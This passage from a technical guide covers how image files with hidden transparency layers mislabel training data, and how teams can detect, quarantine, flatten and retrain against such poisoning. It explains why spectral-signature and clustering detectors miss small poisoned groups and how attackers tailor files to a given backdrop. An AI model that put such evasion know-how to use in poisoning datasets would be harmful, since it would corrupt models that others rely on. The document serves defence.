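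Neighbour checks, like confident learning, can miss wrong labels when the same hidden picture appears in several files. If 11 files contain the same hidden pram and the same wrong label, the ten nearest neighbours of each may be the other ten, and the vote will support the wrong label. Hidden pictures might also group together because they are dark and grey. An auditor could reduce this effect by converting every picture to greyscale and evening out the brightness before calculating the embeddings, though this would need testing.

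Some programs also replace the labels they suspect. *A Data-Centric Framework for Detecting and Correcting Corrupted Labels* (Nguyen et al., 2026) uses neighbours to find pictures that are probably labelled correctly, trains a model on those, and gives the remaining suspects their most likely label. If a picture has a hidden layer, such a program may change its label from "aeroplane" to "pram". The new label is right for the current loader but wrong for any program that composites the file, and the change removes the mismatch that would have revealed the tampering.

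### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model can check a label without any training on the dataset. The auditor shows it the picture and asks whether the label fits, or which of several labels fits best. Guo tested this with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and counted a label as wrong only if both models rejected it. The new human labels for ImageNet served as the correct answers:

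| Pictures checked | Wrong labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 11.0% | 68% | 47% |
| Pictures that eight classifiers all got wrong | 50.7% | 83% | 66% |
| Pictures that CLIP got wrong in all 324 crops | 49.0% | 90% | 72% |

The models were more useful on pictures that classifiers had already picked out as suspicious. Their precision was higher there partly because a larger share of the labels were wrong. On the random sample, the two models wrongly rejected about 2.7 per cent of the correct labels. If they behaved the same way on a dataset with only 1 per cent wrong labels, about 15 per cent of the labels they rejected would actually be wrong.

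Results can also vary sharply between datasets. On ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, a human annotator found errors in about 10 per cent of a sample, and the two models found only 7 per cent of those errors. This comparison is based on one annotator and about 14 errors, but a team should still measure recall on its own images.

The first stage needs no training either. Guo ran 66 public classifiers on ImageNet and kept the 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. Of those with a clear answer, 61 per cent had a wrong label. The 1,892 pictures include only about a fifth of all the wrong labels, so a filter this strict is a good first step but needs to be followed by other checks.

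When using an image-description service to check labels, the auditor should save the training array as an opaque image and submit that instead of the original file, because services may handle transparency differently. In February 2024, Noever and McKee gave Google's Gemini a file that people see as a satellite view of a freeway, and Gemini described a hidden mushroom cloud. A service that composites the image first would describe the freeway, and the wrong label would pass the check.

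### Methods built for poisoned data

Some detectors look for groups of unusual pictures instead of individual wrong labels. They were designed for backdoors, where many poisoned pictures share a trigger. The two classic methods start with a model trained on the suspect data. They collect its activations, the numbers an inner layer produces for each picture, and examine one labelled class at a time.

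Activation clustering reduces each picture's activations to a few numbers and divides the class into two groups. It assumes that the poisoned pictures form the smaller group. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) points out that the algorithm always produces two groups, even in a clean class, so the auditor needs a further test to determine whether the smaller group is suspicious.

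Spectral signatures, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), finds the direction in which the activations of a class vary most. After subtracting the class average, it scores each picture by the square of its position along that direction and removes those with the highest scores. This works if the poisoned pictures cause most of the variation. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) uses the method in a system where several parties train a model together, and justifies it on the grounds that the activations of poisoned pictures become more alike because the model relies on the trigger to give the attacker's answer.

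#### Why small groups escape

If a share ε of a class is poisoned and its average activation lies a distance Δ from that of the clean pictures, the separation adds

ε(1 − ε)Δ²

to the variance in that direction. Suppose Δ is 10, the ordinary variance in that direction is 1, and clean pictures have a variance of 3 in some other direction, perhaps because some aeroplanes are on the ground and others in the air. With 5 per cent poisoned, the total is 1 + 4.75 = 5.75, and the method finds the right direction. With 0.4 per cent, it is only about 1.4, so the method ranks the pictures by an innocent difference.

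Published tests show failures of this kind. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that, with 0.4 per cent of the data poisoned, spectral signatures caught 6 per cent of the poisoned pictures and wrongly flagged 7.3 per cent of the clean ones. Activation clustering found no distinct groups.

Larger groups can escape detection if their activations look normal. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) placed 100 poisoned pictures in a class and used spectral signatures to flag 135 files. In most of the tests, none of the 135 was poisoned. In *PiDAn* (2022), removing the 15 per cent of pictures with the highest scores, as recommended, caught fewer than half of the poisoned ones in ImageNet and fewer than 30 per cent in a traffic-sign dataset. All three papers propose either an attack or a rival defence, so the researchers had a reason to look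 for weaknesses.

A successor, *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026), combines the two scores for medical images. Its method treats the smaller group as suspicious only if it contains at most 35 per cent of the class, and the strictest output also requires a picture's spectral score to be in the top 10 per cent. According to the paper, the size limit does not remove all false alarms on clean data.

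#### Plain mislabels

None of these papers tests the methods on hidden layers or on plain mislabels without a trigger. Their results would probably depend on how similar the hidden pictures are to each other. Fifty hidden prams in a class of 1,000 "aeroplanes" share wheels and hoods, so they might form a group. Fifty pictures from 50 different classes are less likely to form one, because they share little except perhaps their grey look. A single planted file cannot form a group.

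In *Find, Count and Fix*, the final-layer features of mislabelled images had moved so far towards the wrong label by the end of training that they seldom indicated the true class. A backdoor trigger may remain visible in that layer because the model depends on it to produce the attacker's answer, but the model doesn't depend in this way on the features of a mislabelled pram it has memorised. An auditor looking for plain mislabels should therefore use a model from early in training or examine an earlier layer.

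The following expectations come from how the methods work, not from tests:

| Files planted among "aeroplanes" | Confident learning and neighbours | Clustering and spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|
| Many different hidden prams | Likely to find them | May find them if the group is large enough |
| Many copies of one hidden pram | May miss them unless the team groups the copies first | Well suited |
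| Hidden pictures from many classes | Likely to find those the model recognises | Likely to miss them |
| One hidden pram | May find it | Likely to miss it |

### When a reviewer clears a correct flag

All these methods produce a list for people to check, and a reviewer can wrongly approve a flagged file that has a hidden layer. Suppose confident learning gives the aeroplane file a probability of 0.95 for "pram" and flags it. The reviewer opens the original in a web browser, sees an aeroplane with the label "aeroplane", and marks the label as correct. The file goes back into the training set, where the loader again drops the alpha channel and passes the model an image of a pram.

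This sequence is inferred from the mechanism, and none of the sources reports a test of it. Each step has some support, though. Models that drop the alpha channel respond to the hidden picture, and all 20 people in Xia and Chen's study named the visible one.

Adding reviewers doesn't help. In the test-set study, Northcutt and colleagues showed each flagged example to five workers, along with typical examples of the given and suggested classes, and kept the original label if at least three agreed with it. If all five saw an aeroplane, they would all agree with the label "aeroplane". This result wouldn't look unusual, because workers in that study upheld the original label for about half of the flagged examples. A team might conclude that its detector produces too many false alarms and make it less sensitive.

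The review tool should show the reviewer the array that the model receives. To do this, it should run the training loader, stop before normalizing the pixel values, and save the result as an opaque PNG. If the loader also shrinks pictures, the reviewer should see the small version, enlarged without smoothing. A second copy with stretched contrast makes dark pictures easier to see. The team can test the tool by running the four-square test file through it and checking that the greys match the loader's output.

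It also makes sense to have reviewers judge the label before they see the ordinary view, because a reviewer who has already seen a clear aeroplane may dismiss a murky grey picture as a display fault. If the ordinary view then shows a different subject, the reviewer has found a tampered file rather than a false alarm.

### How many pictures to open in a spot check

A random sample can find hidden mislabels without any detector, if reviewers see the right pixels. With 200 in 100,000 pictures, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one is about

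1 − 0.998ⁿ

This gives 45 per cent for 300 pictures and 95 per cent for about 1,500. Reviewers also make mistakes. The annotator in Guo's study missed 4 of 14 known errors, and the third column below assumes the same rate:

| Pictures opened | Contains a hidden mislabel | Reviewer sees the training array but misses 4 in 14 | Reviewer uses the wrong viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 45% | 35% | Near zero |
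| 1,500 | 95% | 88% | Near zero |
| 2,100 | 99% | 95% | Near zero |
| All 100,000 | 100% | Near 100% | Near zero |

The last column does not improve with sample size because the reviewer always sees a picture that fits the label. A team that has opened thousands of files in an ordinary viewer has therefore learned almost nothing about whether they contain hidden layers.

Sampling from the flagged pictures takes much less work. In the ImageNet-like example, 200 of the roughly 11,080 flagged pictures were hidden mislabels, so opening about 165 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the detector caught only half of the 200, the team would need to open about 330. A separate random sample of unflagged pictures is still worthwhile, since the detector may have missed a whole group of copies.

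## Removing suspect images and keeping new ones out

After screening a dataset for suspect files, a team still has to make sure that annotators and the model receive the same picture from every file it keeps. The simplest way is to make a training copy, a single decoded version of each image that annotators open and the model trains on.

### The order of work

1. Keep every original file exactly as it arrived, in storage that nobody can edit, with a note of its source.
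2. Screen the originals.
3. Move suspect files into quarantine, along with anything a program has already made from them.
4. Make one training copy of each remaining image. This means rotating it upright, compositing it onto the chosen backdrop and saving it as an opaque three-channel PNG.
5. Have annotators label that copy, or check existing labels against it.
6. Record a hash of the copy together with its label. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's bytes, and changing any byte almost certainly changes the code.
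7. Check the hashes, then train from the copies.

PNG suits the copies because it is lossless, so any correct decoder returns the same pixel values. If the training program shrinks the copies later, it should use area averaging. Methods that compare labels with content, such as confident learning, come after step 5 because they need both the labels and the training pixels.

Flattening protects the labels only if it happens before the annotators see the images. Suppose annotators label a batch in a web tool with a white page, and a colleague later runs a script that flattens the batch onto black. Every half-transparent pixel is now darker than the annotators saw it, by 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. A black logo on a transparent background becomes a black rectangle. An attacker who anticipates this conversion can make a file that turns into a different recognisable picture, and Xia and Chen made separate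 attack files for systems that composite onto a solid colour. The whole batch passes the alpha check because it is now opaque, and the records show that people reviewed every label.

Other changes to the order cause different problems:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The team flattens the files and deletes the originals before screening | The alpha check finds nothing, and nobody can recover the stored colours |
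| It quarantines files after making the copies | Crops, previews and cached arrays of a suspect file may stay in use |
| It hashes only the originals | Someone can replace a training copy without failing the check |
| Reviewers open the copies, but the training program still opens the originals | The reviews do not apply to the pixels the model receives |
| It screens after labelling | Annotators waste time on files the team will remove, but no label becomes wrong |

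Transparency cannot have misled whoever labelled a fully opaque file, so a team checking a large labelled dataset for this problem only needs to re-examine the files with real transparency. In a set of 100,000 pictures, that would be 2,000 if 2 per cent are transparent.

### Choosing a backdrop

Yi and colleagues suggest that video models composite each frame onto black to match video players. They overstate the benefit when they write that this eliminates the opportunity to exploit the mismatch, because some players use other backgrounds. Of the 12 full-size players in their survey, seven use black, but YouTube, Google Drive, OneDrive and Amazon Drive use grey, and iPhone Photos uses white. Vimeo plays videos on black but puts their thumbnails on white. Most viewers for still images use white.

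A fixed colour protects the labels only if the reviewers see the same result. Take a pixel with a stored grey of 0.20 and an alpha of 0.40:

| Reviewer's backdrop | Model's backdrop | Reviewer sees | Model receives | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Black | Black | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| White | Black | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Mac Preview grey | White | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.25 |

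White and black backgrounds are equally safe as long as the annotators' viewer and the training pipeline use the same one. A team that followed the advice for video while its annotators labelled photographs in a web browser would replace one mismatch with another.

When the backdrops match, flattening also protects against files that the screening missed. If a file with a hidden pram gets through, the model receives the aeroplane that the annotator labelled, as an ordinary grey training example.

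The best background colour then depends on how much of a legitimate image it preserves. White lettering disappears on a white background, as black lettering does on a black one. Mid-grey keeps both visible, at about half the contrast. A reviewer could instead choose white or black for each logo, as long as they do so before labelling and the result is saved in the training copy.

Some training programs put cut-out objects on random backdrops to add variety. Each new backdrop produces a picture that nobody has reviewed, so a team should use only files whose stored and displayed pictures it has already compared.

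### Rejecting, flattening or training on four channels

The quickest policy is to reject every file with real transparency, but the losses can be concentrated in a few classes. A dataset in which only 2 per cent of images are transparent could still lose 400 of its 500 logos. The team should therefore count the losses in each class before deciding.

Flattening keeps those files but removes their transparency, as Noever and McKee point out in their 2025 article. This usually matters little for a classifier. A design program that needs to place a logo on different backgrounds can use the stored original.

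They also propose retraining vision models to read the alpha channel as a fourth input. They call this promising but say it needs a lot of computing power and large datasets with varied transparency. They report no test of it, and there are reasons to doubt it would work well.

A four-channel model receives the stored colour and alpha values, but what a person sees also depends on the backdrop, which isn't in the file. Suppose the colour channels of the aeroplane file contain the pram, and nearly all the other training files are opaque. Alpha is then 1 almost everywhere, so the training set has few examples from which the model could learn what lower values mean. The model may still rely on the colour channels and learn to label the pram "aeroplane". If most of the transparent files are logos, it may instead learn to associate transparency with the label "logo", which an attacker could exploit.

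Adding a fourth input channel to ResNet50 increases the first layer from 9,408 weights to 12,544, a small change in a network of about 25 million. Collecting and labelling enough transparent pictures is harder, and the annotators would still have to view them on some backdrop.

| Type of image | Reject | Flatten | Train on four channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logos | May remove most genuine examples | The logo vanishes if it matches the backdrop | Keeps the outline, but needs many transparent examples |
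| Cut-outs | Removes many product pictures | The model may link a plain background with the product | The model may read the erased background, which is often still in the file |
| Medical images | Few losses if the scans come straight from the scanner | Can change grey levels that matter for a diagnosis | Adds little, since a scan normally has no transparency |

Medical images need the most caution because they are often grey, so the colour limit on hidden layers does not protect them. An alpha channel may also have a legitimate purpose, such as storing a researcher's outline of a tumour. Flattening the image would then brighten or darken part of the scan, and on an X-ray a brighter area can look like denser tissue. Asking the hospital for the original scan is better than guessing a backdrop.

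For most classifiers, the best default is to flatten images onto the same background that reviewers see. Rejecting transparent files makes sense for camera photographs and scans, which have little reason to contain transparency.

### Does the model itself have to change?

Researchers have disagreed about whether fixing this weakness requires changing the model. In February 2024, Noever and McKee wrote that simple patches could not quickly fix the affected systems, which needed retraining and changes to their architecture. They reasoned that developers had built these models around three colour values, so removing the weakness meant rebuilding them. In their article a year later, they listed flattening as a defence that could close off the attack, although they also noted that no patches were known as of 2024. Xia and Chen place the fault in the code that prepares images for the model, and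 the remedies they recommend leave the model unchanged.

The way the attack works supports Xia and Chen's view for a model that has not trained on poisoned files. Such a model correctly recognises whatever picture it receives, so giving it the visible picture is enough. In McKee and Noever's control test, the same ChatGPT model described the visible picture correctly when they submitted it without an alpha layer.

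The same applies to new training. If the team flattens the files before labelling, a standard three-channel network can learn from them correctly.

Flattening new uploads does not change what a model has already learned from hidden mislabels. Noever and McKee are right to call for retraining in this case, but the architecture can stay the same.

Flattening the files before retraining can make wrong labels correct. If annotators viewed the files on white and the team now flattens them onto white, "aeroplane" becomes the right label for the aeroplane file. If the labels came from a program that dropped the alpha channel, however, a correct "pram" becomes wrong after flattening. The team therefore needs to know how it got each label before reusing it.

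Changing the loader can also affect a clean model that is already in use. If the model learned some brands as solid black squares, it may do worse once it receives proper logos. The team should test the model on flattened pictures from each class before making the change.

### Hashes, snapshots and signed records

The main official guidance on protecting training data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), CISA encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review the guidance. It covers all kinds of data, so an image team has to work out how to apply it to transparency.

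The agencies recommend that the makers of a dataset publish a hash of every raw file, and that downloaders discard any file that fails the check. This defends against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures, but not against a file that already contained a hidden layer when the makers first hashed it. The check can also discard many harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. In LAION-400M, discarding every picture that had changed noticeably by April 2022 would have removed about 43 per cent of the dataset.

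Two people can verify the same hash of an original and still see different pictures, because the hash covers the stored colours and alpha values but not the backdrop. A hash of the training copy avoids this problem because the copy is opaque, so the backdrop doesn't affect how it looks. The team needs the first hash to identify the evidence and the second to confirm what the reviewers approved. SHA-256, a common hashing method, produces 32 bytes per file, so both hashes for a million images would take up only about 64 megabytes.

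The NSA and its partners also advise storing a new entry that documents the changes whenever someone permanently resizes, crops or flips an item. Flattening is the same kind of change, and the entry for each training copy could include the hash of the original, the backdrop, the conversion program's version and the name of the person who approved the label. Temporary crops during training do not need entries.

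The agencies want the originals to have digital signatures and anyone who revises an item to sign the new version. The records should go into a ledger that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Before each training run, the team checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the team stops the run and audits the database.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
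| Hash of the original | The file has not changed since someone recorded the hash | That the file was honest, or what a person saw |
| Hash of the training copy | The model is about to train on the reviewed pixels | That the reviewer chose the right label |
| Dataset snapshot | Which files and labels a model trained on | That those files were clean |
| Signed record of origin | Which key signed the file and what its holder declared | That the signer was truthful or that nobody had stolen the key |
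| Supplier's certificate | The supplier declares that it knows of no compromised data | That there is none |

Content credentials are signed records attached to a picture or video that describe its origin and edits. The guidance quotes a warning that this information alone cannot establish whether the content is true. A signed history might show that an image editor added transparency to a camera photograph, but the same edit would look normal in the history of a logo, because people make logos in image editors.

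For pictures from the open web, the agencies suggest trusting an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. A hidden layer could weaken this test, because a matching program that composites a doctored file may count it as another copy of the genuine picture it imitates. The team should therefore keep a copy that is opaque or that it has flattened for review, rather than the first match it downloaded.

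The guidance comes closest to discussing hidden layers in a note about Wikipedia. The agencies warn that it is hard to defend against subtle edits that seem valid to human reviewers but affect how a machine interprets the data. Their example is a hidden watermark, but hidden layers pose the same problem.

They also advise against storing suspicious data. For images with hidden layers, it is safer to apply this advice only to the training database, because an investigator needs the suspect originals. The team should keep those originals in a separate quarantine store that no training program can open.

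A team reporting an incident to a supplier or another user of the dataset benefits from a common vocabulary. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, classifies evasion and poisoning separately. The team should state which one it is reporting, because a supplier that fixes its upload filter may still be distributing a poisoned dataset. NIST describes the document as voluntary guidance, so it does not oblige a supplier to act.

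### When poison turns up after training

If a team finds a hidden image layer in data it has already used, it should first save the model, the dataset snapshot and the quarantined files. Deleting the bad file would remove the best clue to finding any others like it.

The team can first use the record of origin to search everything from the same uploader, domain or supplier. It can then extract the hidden picture's stored colours and look for similar pictures across the dataset, using the RGB-only reading of every original. This can find the same pram hidden under a different visible picture from a different account. The team should also list other models trained on the files, including any built on top of the affected model.

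The new training run should start from scratch or from a model saved before the first suspect file arrived. Continuing from the current model is risky because the poison has already changed its weights. The agencies suggest adding clean data during training to outnumber a few poisoned examples, but they note that this cannot repair a model that has finished training.

To check whether the removal worked, the team should compare the old and new models on clean photographs, class by class, paying most attention to the classes of the hidden pictures. If the old model misclassifies 90 of 500 ordinary pram photographs and the new one misclassifies 30, some of that gap may be chance, because two training runs on the same data can differ. The team should therefore train each model a few times with different random starting values. As a control, they can train another model with the suspect files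 left in and the same number of innocent files removed. If its results on prams match the old model's, the suspect files probably caused the extra errors.

This comparison can miss an attack that targets one particular photograph. A reverse image search may find the colour original of a hidden picture, which the team can then test on both models. If several hidden pictures contain the same small pattern, the team should add that pattern to clean photographs and check whether the old model's answers change.

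Monitoring a deployed model can give an early clue. The agencies say gradual changes in performance are more likely to come from shifts in the incoming data, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. With hidden mislabels, an abrupt change would appear when the team releases a newly trained version, so an ordinary software error in that release could also cause it.

### Can unlearning replace retraining?

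Retraining a large model is expensive. Machine unlearning methods instead aim to adjust a finished model so that it behaves as if it had been retrained without certain examples. *Delta-Influence* (2024) links the growth of the field to privacy laws that give people a right to have their data forgotten.

A team with a poisoned dataset may have found only some of the bad files, whereas a company deleting a customer's photographs knows which ones to remove. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues manipulated 1 per cent of the training data and found that even full retraining left the harm in place when they removed only 80 per cent of the manipulated examples. In a dataset of 50,000 pictures, that would leave 100 of the 500 manipulated pictures. For this reason, *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) argues that a retrained model is not the right standard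 when some of the poison remains.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, an unlearning method that weakens the weights most closely tied to the identified files, did better than retraining in one case. It removed a *BadNets* backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. But it can damage the rest of the model. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) report an average accuracy loss of 5.68 per cent with this method and 1.41 per cent with their improved version.

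This success may not carry over to hidden mislabels. All the files in a *BadNets* attack share a trigger, so weakening the network's response to it in a few files can weaken it for the rest. A network may memorise 50 different prams labelled "aeroplane" separately, so removing ten of them might have little effect on the other 40. This is a prediction based on how the two attacks work, as no published test appears to have used hidden layers.

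Label flipping is a closer comparison. *MUBox* (2025) tested several unlearning methods on a ResNet18 network trained on CIFAR-10, with 2,500 or 5,000 poisoned pictures. It assumed that the model's owner had already identified the poisoned data, which makes the task easier. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned pictures but not with 5,000. Across label flipping and backdoors, success varied widely with the type and setting of the attack.

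Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) reached a more negative conclusion in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*. They used unlearning to try to make poisoned models resemble ones trained only on clean data. According to the summary in *The Unseen Threat* (2026), traces of the attack remained in the models' internal representations and decisions. Pawelczyk and colleagues conclude that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining, and warn that methods without provable guarantees can create false confidence.

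On this evidence, unlearning is at most a temporary measure while a team prepares to retrain. Retraining is also more reliable against hidden alpha layers than against many other kinds of poison, because every file that carries one must have real transparency. A team can therefore list all the possible carriers, but only if it kept the original files and not just converted copies. Even if it cannot tell which ones are malicious, it can leave the whole group out of the new training run, or flatten and relabel it.
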